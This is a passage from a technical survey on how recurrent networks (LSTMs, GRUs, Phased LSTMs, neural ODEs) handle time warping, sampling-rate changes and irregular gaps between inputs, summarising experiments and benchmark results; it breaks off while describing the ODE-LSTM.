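Engineers often start the forget bias at 1 or 2, which is reasonable if the network needs to remember things for a few steps, but not for a hundred. At a bias of 1, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cell's content survives 100 steps, compared with about 37% at a bias of 4.6. The error signal that travels back along the cell during training shrinks by the same factor, so at a bias of 1 there is almost no signal to learn from.

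In their "chrono initialization", Tallec and Ollivier pick T at random for each unit, up to the longest memory they expect the task to need. The layer then starts with a range of memory lengths, and training can change all of them.

These memory lengths are measured in steps, so a ten-second memory requires a forget bias of 4.6 at 10 inputs per second and 6.9 at 100 inputs per second.

### Repeated and padded characters

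To test the theory, Tallec and Ollivier chose a task that is trivial without warping. The network receives a sequence of random characters and, at each one, has to output the character before it. They warped the task by repeating each character in both the input and the correct output. With three repeats, "cab" becomes "cccaaabbb", and the network has to output "c" for as long as it receives "a", then "a" for as long as it receives "b". The number of repeats was the same for every character in one version and varied at random from character to character in another. Two further versions put blanks between the characters instead of repeating them.

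The experiments compared plain, leaky and gated networks, each with 64 units. The gated networks had one gate per unit, as in the derivation, so they were simpler than full LSTMs. Each network trained on 50,000 sequences of 500 characters, and each experiment ran five times.

- The plain networks did much worse than the gated ones as soon as there was a moderate amount of warping.
- The leaky networks solved the task perfectly when the number of repeats or blanks was fixed, but not when it varied.
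- The gated networks solved every version perfectly, at every amount of warping tested.

The derivation predicts this pattern. A gate could help here because neighbouring characters in the original sequence always differed, so the sequence has moved on only when a new character appears. The gate can stay nearly closed during repeated characters and blanks.

Tallec and Ollivier also tested whether the networks could handle warps outside their training range. They trained the networks with 1 to 50 repeats and tested them with 100 or more. At ten times the longest training warp, the gated networks' accuracy had fallen from 100% to around 75%. They did better overall than the plain networks, which never reached 80% even within the training range, but the gated networks' accuracy fell faster at the longest warps. A gated network can therefore handle some unfamiliar paces, but its accuracy still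 depends on the pace.

### What the starting biases are worth

Tallec and Ollivier tested chrono initialization on full LSTMs with 128 units, using two tasks that require long memories. In the copy task, the network receives ten characters, then a long run of filler, then a signal to reproduce the ten characters. With delays of 500 or 2,000 steps, LSTMs with the usual forget bias of 1 did no better than a network with no memory, which can only guess, but LSTMs with chrono initialization did. When the delay varied at random, the two initializations did equally well for delays of up to 500 steps, but chrono initialization did far better for delays of up to 1,000.

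In the adding task, the network receives a long list of numbers, two of them marked, and must output the sum of the marked pair. For lists of 750 numbers, LSTMs with chrono initialization learned about seven times faster.

The gains were much smaller on ordinary data. When an LSTM received images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time in a scrambled order, accuracy rose from 95.4% to 96.3%. With the pixels in their normal order, there was no clear difference. Predicting the next character of Wikipedia text improved only slightly, which Tallec and Ollivier attribute to the importance of recent characters in that task. The copy and adding tasks show that suitable gate biases help an LSTM learn to remember across many steps, but they don't test whether it still works when the pace changes after training.

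### Input that moves too fast for the steps

Gates can handle a slowed-down signal, but there is a limit to how much they can speed up. At α = 2, the leaky update becomes hₖ = 2φ(…) − hₖ₋₁, which reverses the sign of the old memory instead of shrinking it. A gate between 0 and 1 can't produce that update, which would approximate the differential equation poorly anyway.

A gate that is normally 0.01 can easily double to 0.02, but one that is normally 0.9 can hardly rise at all. Slow memories can therefore speed up more than fast ones.

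No choice of gate can recover input that the network never received. If "abcdef" plays at twice the pace while the network takes the same number of steps per second, the network might receive only "ace". *Geometric Deep Learning* makes this point about changes in the input that fall between two samples. Going from 60 frames per second to 30 loses input in this way, whereas going from 60 to 120 gives the network more frames of the same events and only requires it to slow its updates.

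### Guitar amplifiers at the wrong sampling rate

Audio software offers a practical test of what happens when a trained LSTM receives input at a new rate. Musicians use small LSTMs to imitate guitar amplifiers and pedals. These networks usually learn from sound recorded at one rate, such as 44,100 samples per second, but a musician's software may run at 48,000 or 96,000.

Carson, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Rate Independent Recurrent Neural Networks for Audio Effects Processing*, tested 18 LSTMs made for 44,100 samples per second at higher rates. Running them unchanged gave the worst results. One remedy was the leaky update from Tallec and Ollivier's derivation. If the new rate is M times the old one, each new sample covers 1/M of an original step, so α is 1/M. This helped, but less as the rate rose.

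Part of the reason is that training adjusted the network's weights for full steps, in which the new value replaces the old state entirely, so the network is not really an Euler approximation of a differential equation. At four times the sampling rate, the leaky update takes four steps of 1/4, which leave 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of the old state if the new value stays fixed. As the steps get smaller, this fraction approaches 37%, not zero. Carson and colleagues found the same kind of problem in a simple audio filter. As the rate rose, the leaky version's response converged to that of a different filter.

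A much better remedy was to keep the delay in the network's feedback loop constant in seconds, rather than take smaller steps. At twice the original sample rate, each update used the state from two samples ago instead of one. In effect, two copies of the original network ran side by side on alternate samples, each at the rate it was trained for. Compared with the leaky update, this cut the energy of the error by a factor of at least 60, and by as much as 100,000 for some amplifiers.

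Lower sample rates are harder to handle because the network needs a more recent state than any it has stored. A network trained at 48,000 samples per second needs its state from 1/48,000 of a second ago, but at 44,100 samples per second its latest state is slightly older than that. The software has to extrapolate, which can make the network unstable. In *Resampling Filter Design for Multirate Neural Audio Effect Processing*, Carson, Välimäki and colleagues (2025) describe the training rate as "implicitly encoded in the model weights". They avoided extrapolating the state by converting the sound to the training rate and converting the output back afterwards. This added less than a millisecond of delay and left the network unchanged.

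All of these remedies need the new rate as a number, which audio software can supply. Another approach is to vary the spacing of the inputs during training. *Accounting for Hysteresis and Eddy Currents in Finite Element Simulations* (2026) describes a recurrent network for simulating magnetic cores, built to work with software that changes the length of its time steps as it runs. The training procedure reduced sequences to between 10 and 500 evenly spaced points, then resampled them at uneven spacings. It scored the network only at points from the original sequences, so that the network would not learn to imitate the interpolation between them.

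### From twigs to logs

Sometimes the inputs keep arriving at the same rate, but the system the network must predict reacts faster or slower than the one it learned. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (Hirschi, 2026) examines this case using the moisture of dead wood, which helps determine how quickly a wildfire spreads. Researchers sort dead wood by its time constant, which is roughly how long it takes to adjust to a change in the weather. This is about an hour for a twig, 10 or 100 hours for thicker sticks, and 1,000 hours for a log. Automatic sensors provide plenty of data on 10-hour sticks, but measurements of the other classes are scarce.

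Hirschi's thesis first proves a result for a simple model in which the moisture z moves towards a value X set by the weather:

zₖ = a zₖ₋₁ + (1 − a) Xₖ

For a 10-hour stick and hourly steps, a is about 0.905. For wood that reacts γ times as fast, a becomes a^γ. A 1-hour twig reacts 10 times as fast, so its a is 0.905¹⁰, or about 0.37. An LSTM with one unit can follow this model as closely as desired if its two tanh functions are removed. Hirschi sets the forget gate to a, the input gate to 1 − a and the output gate close to 1. Changing the biases of the forget and input gates is then enough to switch to faster or slower wood.

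This calculation uses the exact solution of the differential equation, so it avoids the trouble Euler steps have with fast signals. Multiplying the 10-hour stick's input gate of 0.095 by ten would give 0.95 for a twig, but the exact value is 0.63. The exact gate stays below 1 however fast the wood reacts.

Hirschi checked the formulas on simulated objects cooling from 50 degrees towards 20. An LSTM set up for one cooling rate, then adjusted to others, was never off by more than about 0.002 degrees. The weights came from the formulas, not from training, so the test confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about trained networks.

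The harder test used a trained network with a 64-unit LSTM layer and 21,825 parameters. It had learned from about 65 million hourly sensor readings of 10-hour sticks. For each of the other classes, Hirschi added one number to all 64 forget biases and another to all 64 input biases, and left the other parameters unchanged. He tried 625 pairs and kept the one that best fitted measurements from a field study in Oklahoma in 1996 and 1997. He tested the adjusted network on the last four and a half months of the study. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points of moisture, averaged over 100 versions of the network.

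| Wood | Shift the gate biases only | Retrain all weights, starting from the 10-hour network | Train from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour, all measurements | 10.29 | 5.31 | 6.31 |
| 1-hour, moisture up to 30% | 3.35 | 3.59 | 3.60 |
| 100-hour | 2.38 | 1.75 | 2.60 |
| 1,000-hour | 2.22 | 2.13 | 2.16 |

Hirschi concludes that shifting the biases is about as accurate as the established methods, even though it fits only two numbers. The results support this for twigs that are not very wet. The method did badly on wet twigs, which he attributes to the original sensors, whose readings seem to level off below 28% in rain. Shifting two biases cannot undo what the network learned from those readings. For 100-hour sticks, the method was slightly better than training from scratch but clearly worse than retraining all the weights. For logs, the three methods were too similar in accuracy to rank.

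The fitted biases also only partly support the theory. By the formulas for Hirschi's one-unit model, the forget bias should fall by 2.8 for twigs and rise by 2.3 for 100-hour sticks and 4.7 for logs. The average fitted shifts were −1.31, +1.89 and +1.15. All three have the right sign, but the shift for logs is the smallest when it should be the largest. The input biases varied so much that some versions of the network had a shift in the wrong direction for every class of wood. The predictions for 100-hour sticks and logs also changed over time in much the same way, despite the tenfold difference in time constant.

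One reason may be that the biases alone don't determine a trained network's time scale, because the inputs and the connections between units also affect how long it remembers. The original network's average forget bias was 1.14, which would correspond to a memory of about four steps, although the sticks had a time constant of ten. The data are also limited. All the Oklahoma measurements came from one place, and the test period lasted about 3,350 hours, little more than three time constants of a log.

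### Changes of pace that the gates miss

In the wildfire study, a person knew that logs react more slowly than sticks and adjusted the gates accordingly. A network that has to adjust its own gates can use only its inputs. Tallec and Ollivier acknowledge in a footnote that the network has to learn the warp from "the data seen so far".

Their test sequences made the warp easy to detect because the network received every repeated character and every blank as an input. Without the blanks, a padded sequence is identical to an unpadded one, so the gates cannot respond to the padding.

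A silent pause has the same effect, because the network doesn't compute its gates until the next input arrives. The forget gate can then clear the memory, but only if something about that input suggests a long gap. A sudden drop in temperature might suggest one if such drops in the training data usually came after long gaps.

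## Is it enough to tell the network how much time has passed?

A recurrent network can respond to a pause between inputs if the program running it measures the gap and supplies that measurement with the next input. Researchers have used the measurement in four main ways: they feed it in as an ordinary number, encode it as a set of sine waves, use it to decay the network's memory, or use it to control a gate that opens periodically. On many tasks the choice hardly affects accuracy, provided the training data cover the gaps the network will encounter later. The choice matters more when sequences are long, training is short or gaps fall outside the trained range.

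### The gap as an ordinary input

The easiest method is to append Δt to the input xₖ. Each gate then gets one extra term, Δt multiplied by a learned weight.

The memory that keeps 99% of its content per second should keep 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, after a 10-second gap. A forget gate of the form σ(wΔt + b) gives the right values at both 1 and 10 seconds if w is −0.261 and b is 4.856. But after a 60-second gap, this gate keeps 0.002% of the content when it should keep 55%, because wΔt + b falls below zero at about 19 seconds and the gate closes quickly as the gap grows beyond that.

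Giving the network the logarithm of the gap reduces the error. A gate with a weight of −1 on ln Δt keeps 99% of the stored value after 1 second, 91% after 10 and 62% after 60. A network with many units can combine several gates to follow the correct curve more closely, but training fits the curve only at the gap lengths in the training data and doesn't constrain the network's response to longer gaps.

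Much of the research on this question uses the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRU is the gated network that Tallec and Ollivier derived, plus a gate that sets how much of the old state goes into the new content. Lukoševičius and Uselis point out that a GRU that receives Δt as an input can learn to make its main gate, g, proportional to the gap. It then behaves much like their own design, which multiplies the gate by the gap directly.

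They also measured how much supplying the gaps improves recognition. They took recordings of hand gestures, each with 900 data points, and kept a random 10% of the points. A GRU that received only the remaining values recognized 77.3% of the gestures, and one that also received the gaps between them recognized 86.1%. The gaps improved an LSTM by the same amount, from 79.4% to 88.2%. A GRU with the gap built into its update recognized 89.3%.

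Including the time gaps helped much less in another of their tests, which used oxygen isotopes from mineral deposits in an Indian cave. The typical prediction error was 0.351 for a GRU without the gaps, 0.366 with the gaps as input and 0.349 with the gaps built in. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, and the test set had only 50 points.

Giving a network the time gap as an input helps less if training can't adjust the weights that use it. In an echo state network, the recurrent weights keep their random starting values and training sets only the output weights. Lukoševičius and Uselis tested such a network with the gap as an extra input. On the Lorenz system, it did almost as well as a network whose update used the true gap. On a second chaotic system, which requires more memory, it did no better than a network without the gap, and it did worse when the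 spacing was very uneven.

### Times as sine waves

Transformers often represent a word's position in a text by the values of several sine and cosine waves at that position. Sousa, Pereira and Soares (2020), in *Improving Irregularly Sampled Time Series Learning with Dense Descriptors of Time*, applied the same idea to physical time. For an observation at time t, the encoding contains pairs of numbers

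sin(t / M^(2i/d)) and cos(t / M^(2i/d)),

where M is the longest time to represent, d is the number of values in the encoding, and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. They used a maximum of 48 hours and 32 values, which gives wavelengths from about 6 hours to 237 hours.

Every value in the sine–cosine encoding lies between −1 and 1, so a long silence can't produce a huge input. A delay of a given length rotates each sine–cosine pair by the same angle no matter when the delay starts. The network can therefore compute the interval between any two observations from their encodings, without adding up the gaps in between.

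Waves repeat, so one with a period of 60 seconds has the same value after 10 seconds as after 70. Mixing wavelengths delays repetition of the whole encoding, beyond 48 hours with the settings above, but each single wave is still ambiguous. *Between Linear and Sinusoidal* (2025) makes this objection in work on attention networks for graphs, and proposes an encoding that grows in proportion to the time difference.

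Sousa and colleagues tested their encoding on intensive care records. One task was to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in hospital, and none of the ways they described time made much difference to the results. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An LSTM without any time information scored 0.855. Adding the sine waves to its inputs lowered the score to 0.846, while adding time intervals and markers for missing measurements gave 0.854. In a version of the LSTM with an attention layer, sine waves raised the score from 0.851 to 0.856, about as much as the scores varied between runs.

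### A memory that fades during the gap

A designer can also build the decay into the network instead of leaving training to discover it. Before each new input, the network shrinks its old state by the same exponential factor as a leaking capacitor's charge:

h′ = e^(−Δt/τ) hₖ₋₁, then hₖ = F(h′, xₖ)

For the memory that keeps 99% of its value each second, τ is 99.5 seconds. Fading for 4 seconds and then for 6 has the same effect as fading for 10, because 0.99⁴ × 0.99⁶ = 0.99¹⁰. So an extra input in the middle of a gap doesn't affect the total decay, provided F itself doesn't change the memory.

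Lukoševičius and Uselis's update replaces the exponential curve with a straight line, which for this memory is 1 − 0.01Δt. The line works for short gaps but reaches zero at 100 seconds and then turns negative. To prevent this, they divide all gaps by the longest one, but a single very long gap then makes the others tiny. Alternatively, they replace Δt with 1 − e^(−Δt), which never exceeds 1. The table shows how much of the memory each rule keeps without these corrections.

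| Gap | Exponential decay | Gate with Δt as input | Gate with ln Δt as input | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 90% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| 60 seconds | 55% | 0.002% | 62% | 40% |
| 200 seconds | 13% | almost 0 | 33% | −100% |

The exponential column is correct by definition because the example assumes exponential decay. A single exponential would also be the wrong shape for a task that requires a memory to stay intact for a minute and then vanish.

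Several published designs use decay in different places:

- GRU-D, from 2018, applies it to the hidden state and also to missing inputs. Stec, Klabjan and Utke (2018), in *Unified recurrent neural network for many feature types*, describe how a missing measurement moves from its last recorded value towards that variable's average as time passes.
- The time-aware LSTM, from 2017, first computes a short-term part of the cell, tanh(W c + b). It shrinks only this part during the gap and then adds back the rest, so a long silence doesn't erase everything.
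- The CT-GRU of Mozer and colleagues keeps several copies of each memory, each with its own time constant, and learns how to divide new content among them.

In the CT-GRU, the update for the copy with time constant τᵢ is

hₖ,ᵢ = [(1 − sₖ,ᵢ) hₖ₋₁,ᵢ + sₖ,ᵢ qₖ] e^(−Δtₖ/τᵢ),

where qₖ is the new content, sₖ,ᵢ is the share that goes to copy i, and Δtₖ is the gap until the next event. The time constants stay fixed, each about 3.16 times the one before. If the network chooses to store something with a time constant of 30 seconds, about 65% goes to the 31.6-second copy, 19% to the 10-second copy and 15% to the 100-second copy. The mixture has roughly the right half-life. No mixture can last longer than the slowest copy, so the designer has to know the relevant range of times in advance.

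### A gate that opens periodically

In the Phased LSTM of Neil and colleagues, each unit has an extra gate that opens briefly once per cycle. The timestamp t determines the position in the cycle, u, and this determines how far the gate is open, m:

- u = ((t − s) mod P) / P
- m = 2u/r, if u is below r/2
- m = 2 − 2u/r, if u is between r/2 and r
- m = εu, for the rest of the cycle

P is the length of the cycle in physical time, s shifts its start, and r is the fraction of the cycle for which the gate is open. The operation "mod P" gives the remainder after division by P. The constant ε allows a small leak of 0.001 during training, so that some error signal gets through the closed gate, and is zero afterwards. The gate then blends the ordinary LSTM result, c̃ₖ, with the old cell:

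cₖ = mₖ ⊙ c̃ₖ + (1 − mₖ) ⊙ cₖ₋₁

The hidden state follows the same rule. With a 100-millisecond cycle and r at 0.05, a unit can change only during a 5-millisecond window in each cycle, so inputs that arrive outside that window have no effect on it.

With this mechanism and a forget gate of 0.99, the first input after a 10-second silence leaves between 99% and 100% of the cell's content, depending on where in the cycle it falls, rather than 90%. The periodic gate controls which inputs may change the memory but, unlike decay, doesn't control how much of the memory survives a gap.

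The periodic gate does make memories last longer when inputs keep coming. A gate with r = 0.05 is, on average, 2.5% open over a full cycle. With one input per second and a forget gate of 0.99, this extends the memory's half-life from 69 seconds to about 46 minutes. The gate also helps training, because the error signal passes back through far fewer updates.

### Ten times as many samples

Neil and colleagues tested whether the Phased LSTM could recognize sine waves with a period of 5 to 6 milliseconds among waves with periods from 1 to 100 milliseconds. Half the examples were in the target range, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They compared the Phased LSTM with an ordinary LSTM and with one that used batch normalization, which rescales values inside a network to speed up training. Both comparison networks received the timestamp of each sample as an extra input.

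| Sampling | Ordinary LSTMs | Phased LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1 millisecond | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Every 0.1 milliseconds | Close to guessing | Slightly better than at 1 millisecond |
| At irregular times, same number of samples as at 1 millisecond | Much lower accuracy | About as good as at 1 millisecond |

The test seems to measure how quickly each design learns from each kind of data, rather than how a trained network handles a new sampling rate. Neil and colleagues never state whether they trained separate networks for each kind of sampling, but their wording implies that they did. They compare accuracy "for the same number of epochs" (passes through the training data), and presume that the ordinary LSTMs would recover at the higher rate if they trained for long enough.

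At the higher sampling rate, an example has 150 to 1,250 samples instead of 15 to 125. An ordinary LSTM updates at every sample, so it has to learn across ten times as many steps, even if it receives timestamps. The periodic gates reduce the number of steps because each unit skips most of the samples. Neil and colleagues tried adjusting the ordinary LSTMs' gate biases, but this didn't eliminate the difference.

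Sequence length can't explain the failure at irregular times, because the number of samples was the same as in the easy case. The form of the time input may be part of the reason. The ordinary LSTMs received timestamps counted from a varying starting point, so they had to learn to subtract consecutive timestamps to find the gap. The task also suits the Phased LSTM unusually well, because its gates started with periods between about 1 and 20 milliseconds, a range that includes the 5 to 6 millisecond period the network had to detect.

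In a second experiment, the networks had to identify handwritten digits from the output of an event-driven camera. After one pass through the training data, the Phased LSTM recognized 90.3% of digits and the batch-normalized LSTM recognized 40.9%. After full training, the gap had nearly closed, with scores of 97.3% and 96.9%.

That experiment also tested the networks at a lower event rate than the one used in training. They were trained on a random 75% of the camera's events. With only 40% of the events, which makes the gaps longer, the Phased LSTM scored 95.1% and the other LSTM 94.8%. Both remained accurate, though the event rate changed less than twofold. The main practical advantage of the periodic gates was that they reduced computation, from 3,153 updates per unit for each recording to about 159.

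### A year of work and no difference

Mozer and colleagues expected a network with built-in decay to be more accurate than one that received the time gap as an ordinary input. They argued that the ordinary input leaves the network with too few constraints, just as image networks do worse without a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. They compared the CT-GRU, which has built-in decay, with an ordinary GRU that received the gaps before and after each event. The two were almost equally accurate across eleven datasets, six artificial and five natural.

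The artificial tasks required accurate timing. In one, the network received a command to store a symbol for 1, 10 or 100 units of time and later had to report whether the symbol was still valid. The GRU scored 98.8% and the CT-GRU 98.7%, although the CT-GRU's memory ended more sharply at the 100-unit limit. In another, the network had to decide whether the gaps after four symbols followed a fixed rhythm, which is impossible unless it is given the lengths of the gaps. With that information, both networks did better than a GRU without it, and the two made nearly the same mistakes.

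To check that the CT-GRU was using its decay, Mozer and colleagues switched the decay off on two tasks, and accuracy fell. Over about a year, they also developed dozens of other designs with built-in decay, but none beat a GRU or LSTM that received the time gap as an input.

The natural datasets contained people's posts on Reddit, their music choices, their visits to news pages, and their practice of Spanish and Japanese vocabulary. On these datasets, removing the gaps from the GRU's input caused "at most a 5% drop toward baseline", where the baseline was a simple rule such as predicting a repeat of the last event. This was surprising for vocabulary, since people forget words as time passes. Because a network could do nearly as well without the gaps, these five datasets provide little evidence about the best way to supply them. The artificial tasks are stronger evidence that a plain number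 is enough.

### Why the two findings are compatible

The sine-wave test stopped every network after the same amount of training. Mozer and colleagues instead trained each network until its accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, which gives slower networks time to catch up. The digit experiment fits this explanation, since a difference of almost 50 percentage points after one pass through the data shrank to less than half a point with more training.

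The Phased LSTM skips inputs, which helps with long sequences. The CT-GRU updates at every event, as the GRU does, so it doesn't get this benefit. Most of the artificial sequences were also short, at about 100 events. The longest had around 1,000, and the CT-GRU had no advantage even there, as one would expect if the benefit comes from skipping.

The form of the time input also differed. A GRU that receives the gap can feed it straight into a gate, whereas an LSTM that receives a timestamp has to store the previous timestamp and subtract it from the current one to get the gap.

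Neither study tested gaps well outside the training range. Mozer and colleagues generated their artificial training and test sequences in the same way, and the sine-wave study apparently used the same kind of sampling for training and testing. If no gap exceeded 10 seconds, a forget gate that is right at 1 and 10 seconds but badly wrong at 60 would have passed both tests. Equal accuracy on familiar gaps is therefore weak evidence that supplying elapsed time as a plain input is enough for an agent that usually waits seconds and occasionally waits a day.

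### GRUwE and the newer benchmarks

Since 2018, researchers have proposed increasingly complex models for irregular data, including transformers, graph networks and neural differential equations. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2025), in *Still Competitive*, tested whether a simple recurrent network could keep up. Their network, GRUwE, is a GRU whose state fades between inputs by the factor

exp(−max(0, wΔt + b)),

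with a learned w and b for each unit. With w at 0.01 and b at 0, a unit keeps about 99% per second. With w at 0 and b at 0.01, it keeps about 99% per step, whatever the gap. Training can thus choose for each unit whether it fades by the second or by the step. To make a forecast, GRUwE applies the same fading to carry its state forward to the requested time.

They compared it with other models at predicting the next measurement from weather stations and hospital patients. The table gives mean squared errors in units of 0.01, so lower is better.

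| Dataset | GRU with gap as input | GRU-D | GRUwE | Best of the more complex models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather stations | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| PhysioNet (intensive care) | 0.449 | 0.672 | 0.261 | 0.233 |
| MIMIC-III (hospital), large version | 1.41 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.19 |
| MIMIC-III, small version | 68.6 | 66.2 | 46.5 | 46.9 |

On every dataset, GRUwE beat the GRU that received the time gap as a plain input. This seems to contradict the null result from 2017. Decay alone can't account for the difference, because GRU-D also uses decay and did worse than the plain input on PhysioNet. Joshi and Hauskrecht attribute GRUwE's advantage over GRU-D partly to how it handles missing measurements: it replaces them with zeros and marks them as missing instead of estimating them. The large version of MIMIC-III has many variables but only 1,000 training and 200 test examples.

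In a better-controlled comparison, Joshi and Hauskrecht changed only the function of time inside GRUwE. On PhysioNet, the error was 0.253 with learned exponentials, 0.359 with sine waves and 0.925 with straight lines. Exponentials also did best on the other three datasets. When the exponentials were frozen at their random starting values, the PhysioNet error was almost the same, at 0.256. The shape of the decay seems to have mattered more here than the exact rates, perhaps because a network with many units already has a useful range of rates at the start.

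On sequences of events, such as taxi trips and product reviews, the results were closer to those from 2017. GRUwE predicted the time of the next event only slightly better than RMTPP, an older recurrent model that takes times as ordinary inputs. Its typical error was 0.1% to 4% lower on the four datasets. Its advantage was clearer in predicting the type of the next event, where its error rate was 1 to 6 percentage points lower.

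The usual datasets may also be poor tests of how well a model uses time. In *Physiome-ODE*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GraFITi, a graph-based model, without giving it the future time for which it had to make a prediction, so it could forecast only one constant value per variable. On PhysioNet and on MIMIC-IV, a newer collection of hospital records, this version still beat all four models based on differential equations, and on MIMIC-III it was about level with the best of them. Restoring the time reduced GraFITi's error on PhysioNet only from 0.407 to 0.401.

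Klötergens and colleagues then generated 50 datasets from published equations for biological processes, adding noise and removing 80% of the observations at random. Time mattered far more on some of these datasets. On one, the constant forecast had an error of 0.742, compared with 0.084 for the best model, LinODEnet. LinODEnet, which uses a linear differential equation to describe the changes between observations, also had the best average rank. But two other models based on differential equations ranked below the constant forecast, so a continuous-time design does not guarantee good forecasts. The benchmark also favours such models to some extent, because its data came from differential equations.

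Many tests on irregular data don't measure how well a model handles uneven gaps. In *PYRREGULAR*, Spinnato and Landi (2025) distinguish uneven sampling, where the gaps vary, from partial observation, where some expected values are missing, and either can occur without the other. The standard software libraries for classifying time series typically fill in the missing values and discard the timestamps, so a model can do well in a test that uses them without receiving the lengths of the gaps. To allow broader comparisons, Spinnato and Landi assembled 34 irregular datasets in a format that keeps the timestamps and ran 12 classifiers on them.

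### What fading can't represent

A decaying state suits information that becomes less relevant with time, such as an old temperature reading or last week's purchase. It is less suited to things that keep changing between inputs. In GRUwE, each entry of the state can only move towards zero during the gap. The forecast is a weighted sum of these entries, so it can rise before it falls if a negative entry fades faster than a positive one. But as the gap grows, the forecast settles at a constant.

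A tide gauge might send one reading and then nothing for a week, while the water rises and falls about 14 times. Giving a network the exact gap would be enough for it to predict the new level if its state went through the same cycle during the silence. But a state that only fades will be near zero by the end of the week, whether the tide is high or low.

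## What do neural differential equations add between observations?

Neural differential equations replace fixed decay with a learned rule for how a recurrent network's hidden state changes between inputs. A network tracking the tide, for example, could keep its state rising and falling through a week without readings. These models have worked well at filling in missing measurements of physical systems, but simpler recurrent networks beat many of them in recent benchmarks. Neural differential equations also still need an outside clock to measure each gap between inputs.

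### A network that gives a rate of change

In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, a neural network f supplies the rate of change of the hidden state:

dh/dt = f(h(t), t)

A program called a solver computes a later state from a known one, for example by taking small Euler steps across the gap. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, or RK4, evaluates f four times per step and combines the results, which makes the error much smaller. Training adjusts the weights in f so that the solver's output fits the data.

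For time series, researchers often leave t out of f, so that a given state always changes in the same way. Exponential decay is then the special case f(h) = −h/τ. Two numbers a and b are enough for a tide:

da/dt = −ωb, db/dt = ωa

The pair (a, b) moves around a circle, so a rises and falls indefinitely. With ω at 0.506 per hour, one cycle takes 12.4 hours.

### ODE-RNN through a short gap and a long one

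Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud (2019), in *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series*, combined a neural ODE with a recurrent network. Their ODE-RNN does two things for each input:

1. The solver carries the old state across the gap: h′ₖ = ODESolve(f, hₖ₋₁, tₖ₋₁, tₖ).
2. An ordinary recurrent update adds the new input: hₖ = F(h′ₖ, xₖ).

The state therefore changes smoothly between inputs and jumps at each one. Only the solver receives the timestamps, so the gap affects F only through h′ₖ.

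Suppose the state is (1, 0) after an input, and the learned f rotates it through a full circle every 8 seconds while shrinking it with a time constant of 10 seconds.

| | 2-second gap | 30-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Turns completed | ¼ | 3¾ |
| Length remaining | 82% | 5% |
| State when the next input arrives | (0, 0.82) | (0, −0.05) |
| Euler steps of 0.01 seconds | 200 | 3,000 |

Even if the next input is the same in both cases, F produces different results because it starts from different states. An ordinary recurrent network would start from (1, 0) both times. A network with plain decay would start from (0.82, 0) or (0.05, 0), and no gap could make the first entry negative or the second entry nonzero.

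The solver has to integrate across the whole gap between observations, even though no input arrives during it. Rubanova and colleagues found that an ODE-RNN took 60% longer to run than a standard GRU. The amount of computation depends on the length of the interval and the complexity of the dynamics, so sparse data do not reduce it.

### One trajectory for the whole sequence

The ODE-RNN's state has to represent both how a system evolves and how each measurement changes the network's estimate of it. A Latent ODE separates the two:

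1. An encoder reads the observations and produces a mean and a spread for the starting state z₀.
2. The program draws a value of z₀ from that distribution.
3. A solver computes a single trajectory from z₀, with no jumps.
4. Another network converts the state at any requested time into a prediction.

Drawing several values of z₀ shows how uncertain the prediction is. The design suits measurements that don't change the system, such as taking a patient's temperature.

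Chen and colleagues' original version used an ordinary recurrent network as the encoder, and Rubanova and colleagues replaced it with an ODE-RNN. They trained both versions on waves of varying frequency, using 20 irregularly spaced points from the first half of an interval to predict the second half. The new version continued the waves far beyond the training interval, while the old one did not continue them well.

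A Latent ODE is less convenient for a live stream. Schirmer, Eltayeb and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Irregular Time Series with Continuous Recurrent Units* that it has no mechanism for updating its trajectory with new observations. The program has to rerun the encoder to get a new starting state.

### Falling robots and intensive-care records

In their main test, Rubanova and colleagues used 10,000 simulations of a one-legged robot tumbling through the air and landing. Each simulation had 14 measurements at each of 100 time points. The models received between 10% and 50% of the time points and were scored on all 100. The table gives mean squared errors in units of 0.01.

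| Model | 10% of points | 50% of points |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with gap as input | 2.454 | 0.785 |
| GRU-D | 1.968 | 0.748 |
| ODE-RNN | 1.647 | 0.665 |
| Latent ODE, ordinary encoder | 2.477 | 0.447 |
| Latent ODE, ODE-RNN encoder | 0.360 | 0.285 |

Learned dynamics helped most when the data were sparse. The Latent ODE's large lead over the first three models is partly due to the task. Its encoder reads all the available points before reconstructing any, whereas the other models predict each point from earlier ones. The task also suits the Latent ODE because the robot's starting state determines its whole fall, as the model assumes.

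The ODE-RNN was poor at long forecasts. When the models received 10% of the points from the first half of a simulation and had to predict the second half, its error was 13.5, compared with 7.3 for the recurrent network that took the time gap as an input and 1.4 for the Latent ODE. The ODE-RNN and the recurrent network were trained only to predict one step ahead.

On records from 8,000 intensive-care patients, the ODE-RNN filled in measurements with an error of 0.00236, compared with 0.00352 for a network that took the gap as an ordinary input and 0.00322 for one that used exponential decay. The choice of model mattered less for predicting whether a patient would die in hospital. The ODE-RNN scored 0.833 and GRU-D 0.818, where guessing would score 0.5, and Rubanova and colleagues describe these results as similar. They suggest that modelling the dynamics between measurements may not matter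 when making one prediction from a whole record.

They also used a Latent ODE to predict when measurements would be taken, since doctors may order more tests for a patient whose condition is changing. It modelled the timing reasonably well, but this didn't improve the mortality predictions.

### A memory the solver leaves alone

Lechner and Hasani (2020) proved in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies in Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* that the error signal in an ODE-RNN can vanish or explode as it passes back through the differential equation, regardless of the solver. The exceptions are special cases, such as an f that leaves the state constant.

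Their ODE-LSTM keeps the long-term memory out of the solver:

- (cₖ, h′ₖ) = LSTM(cₖ₋₁, hₖ₋₁, xₖ)
- hₖ = ODESolve(f, h′ₖ, tₖ − tₖ₋₁)

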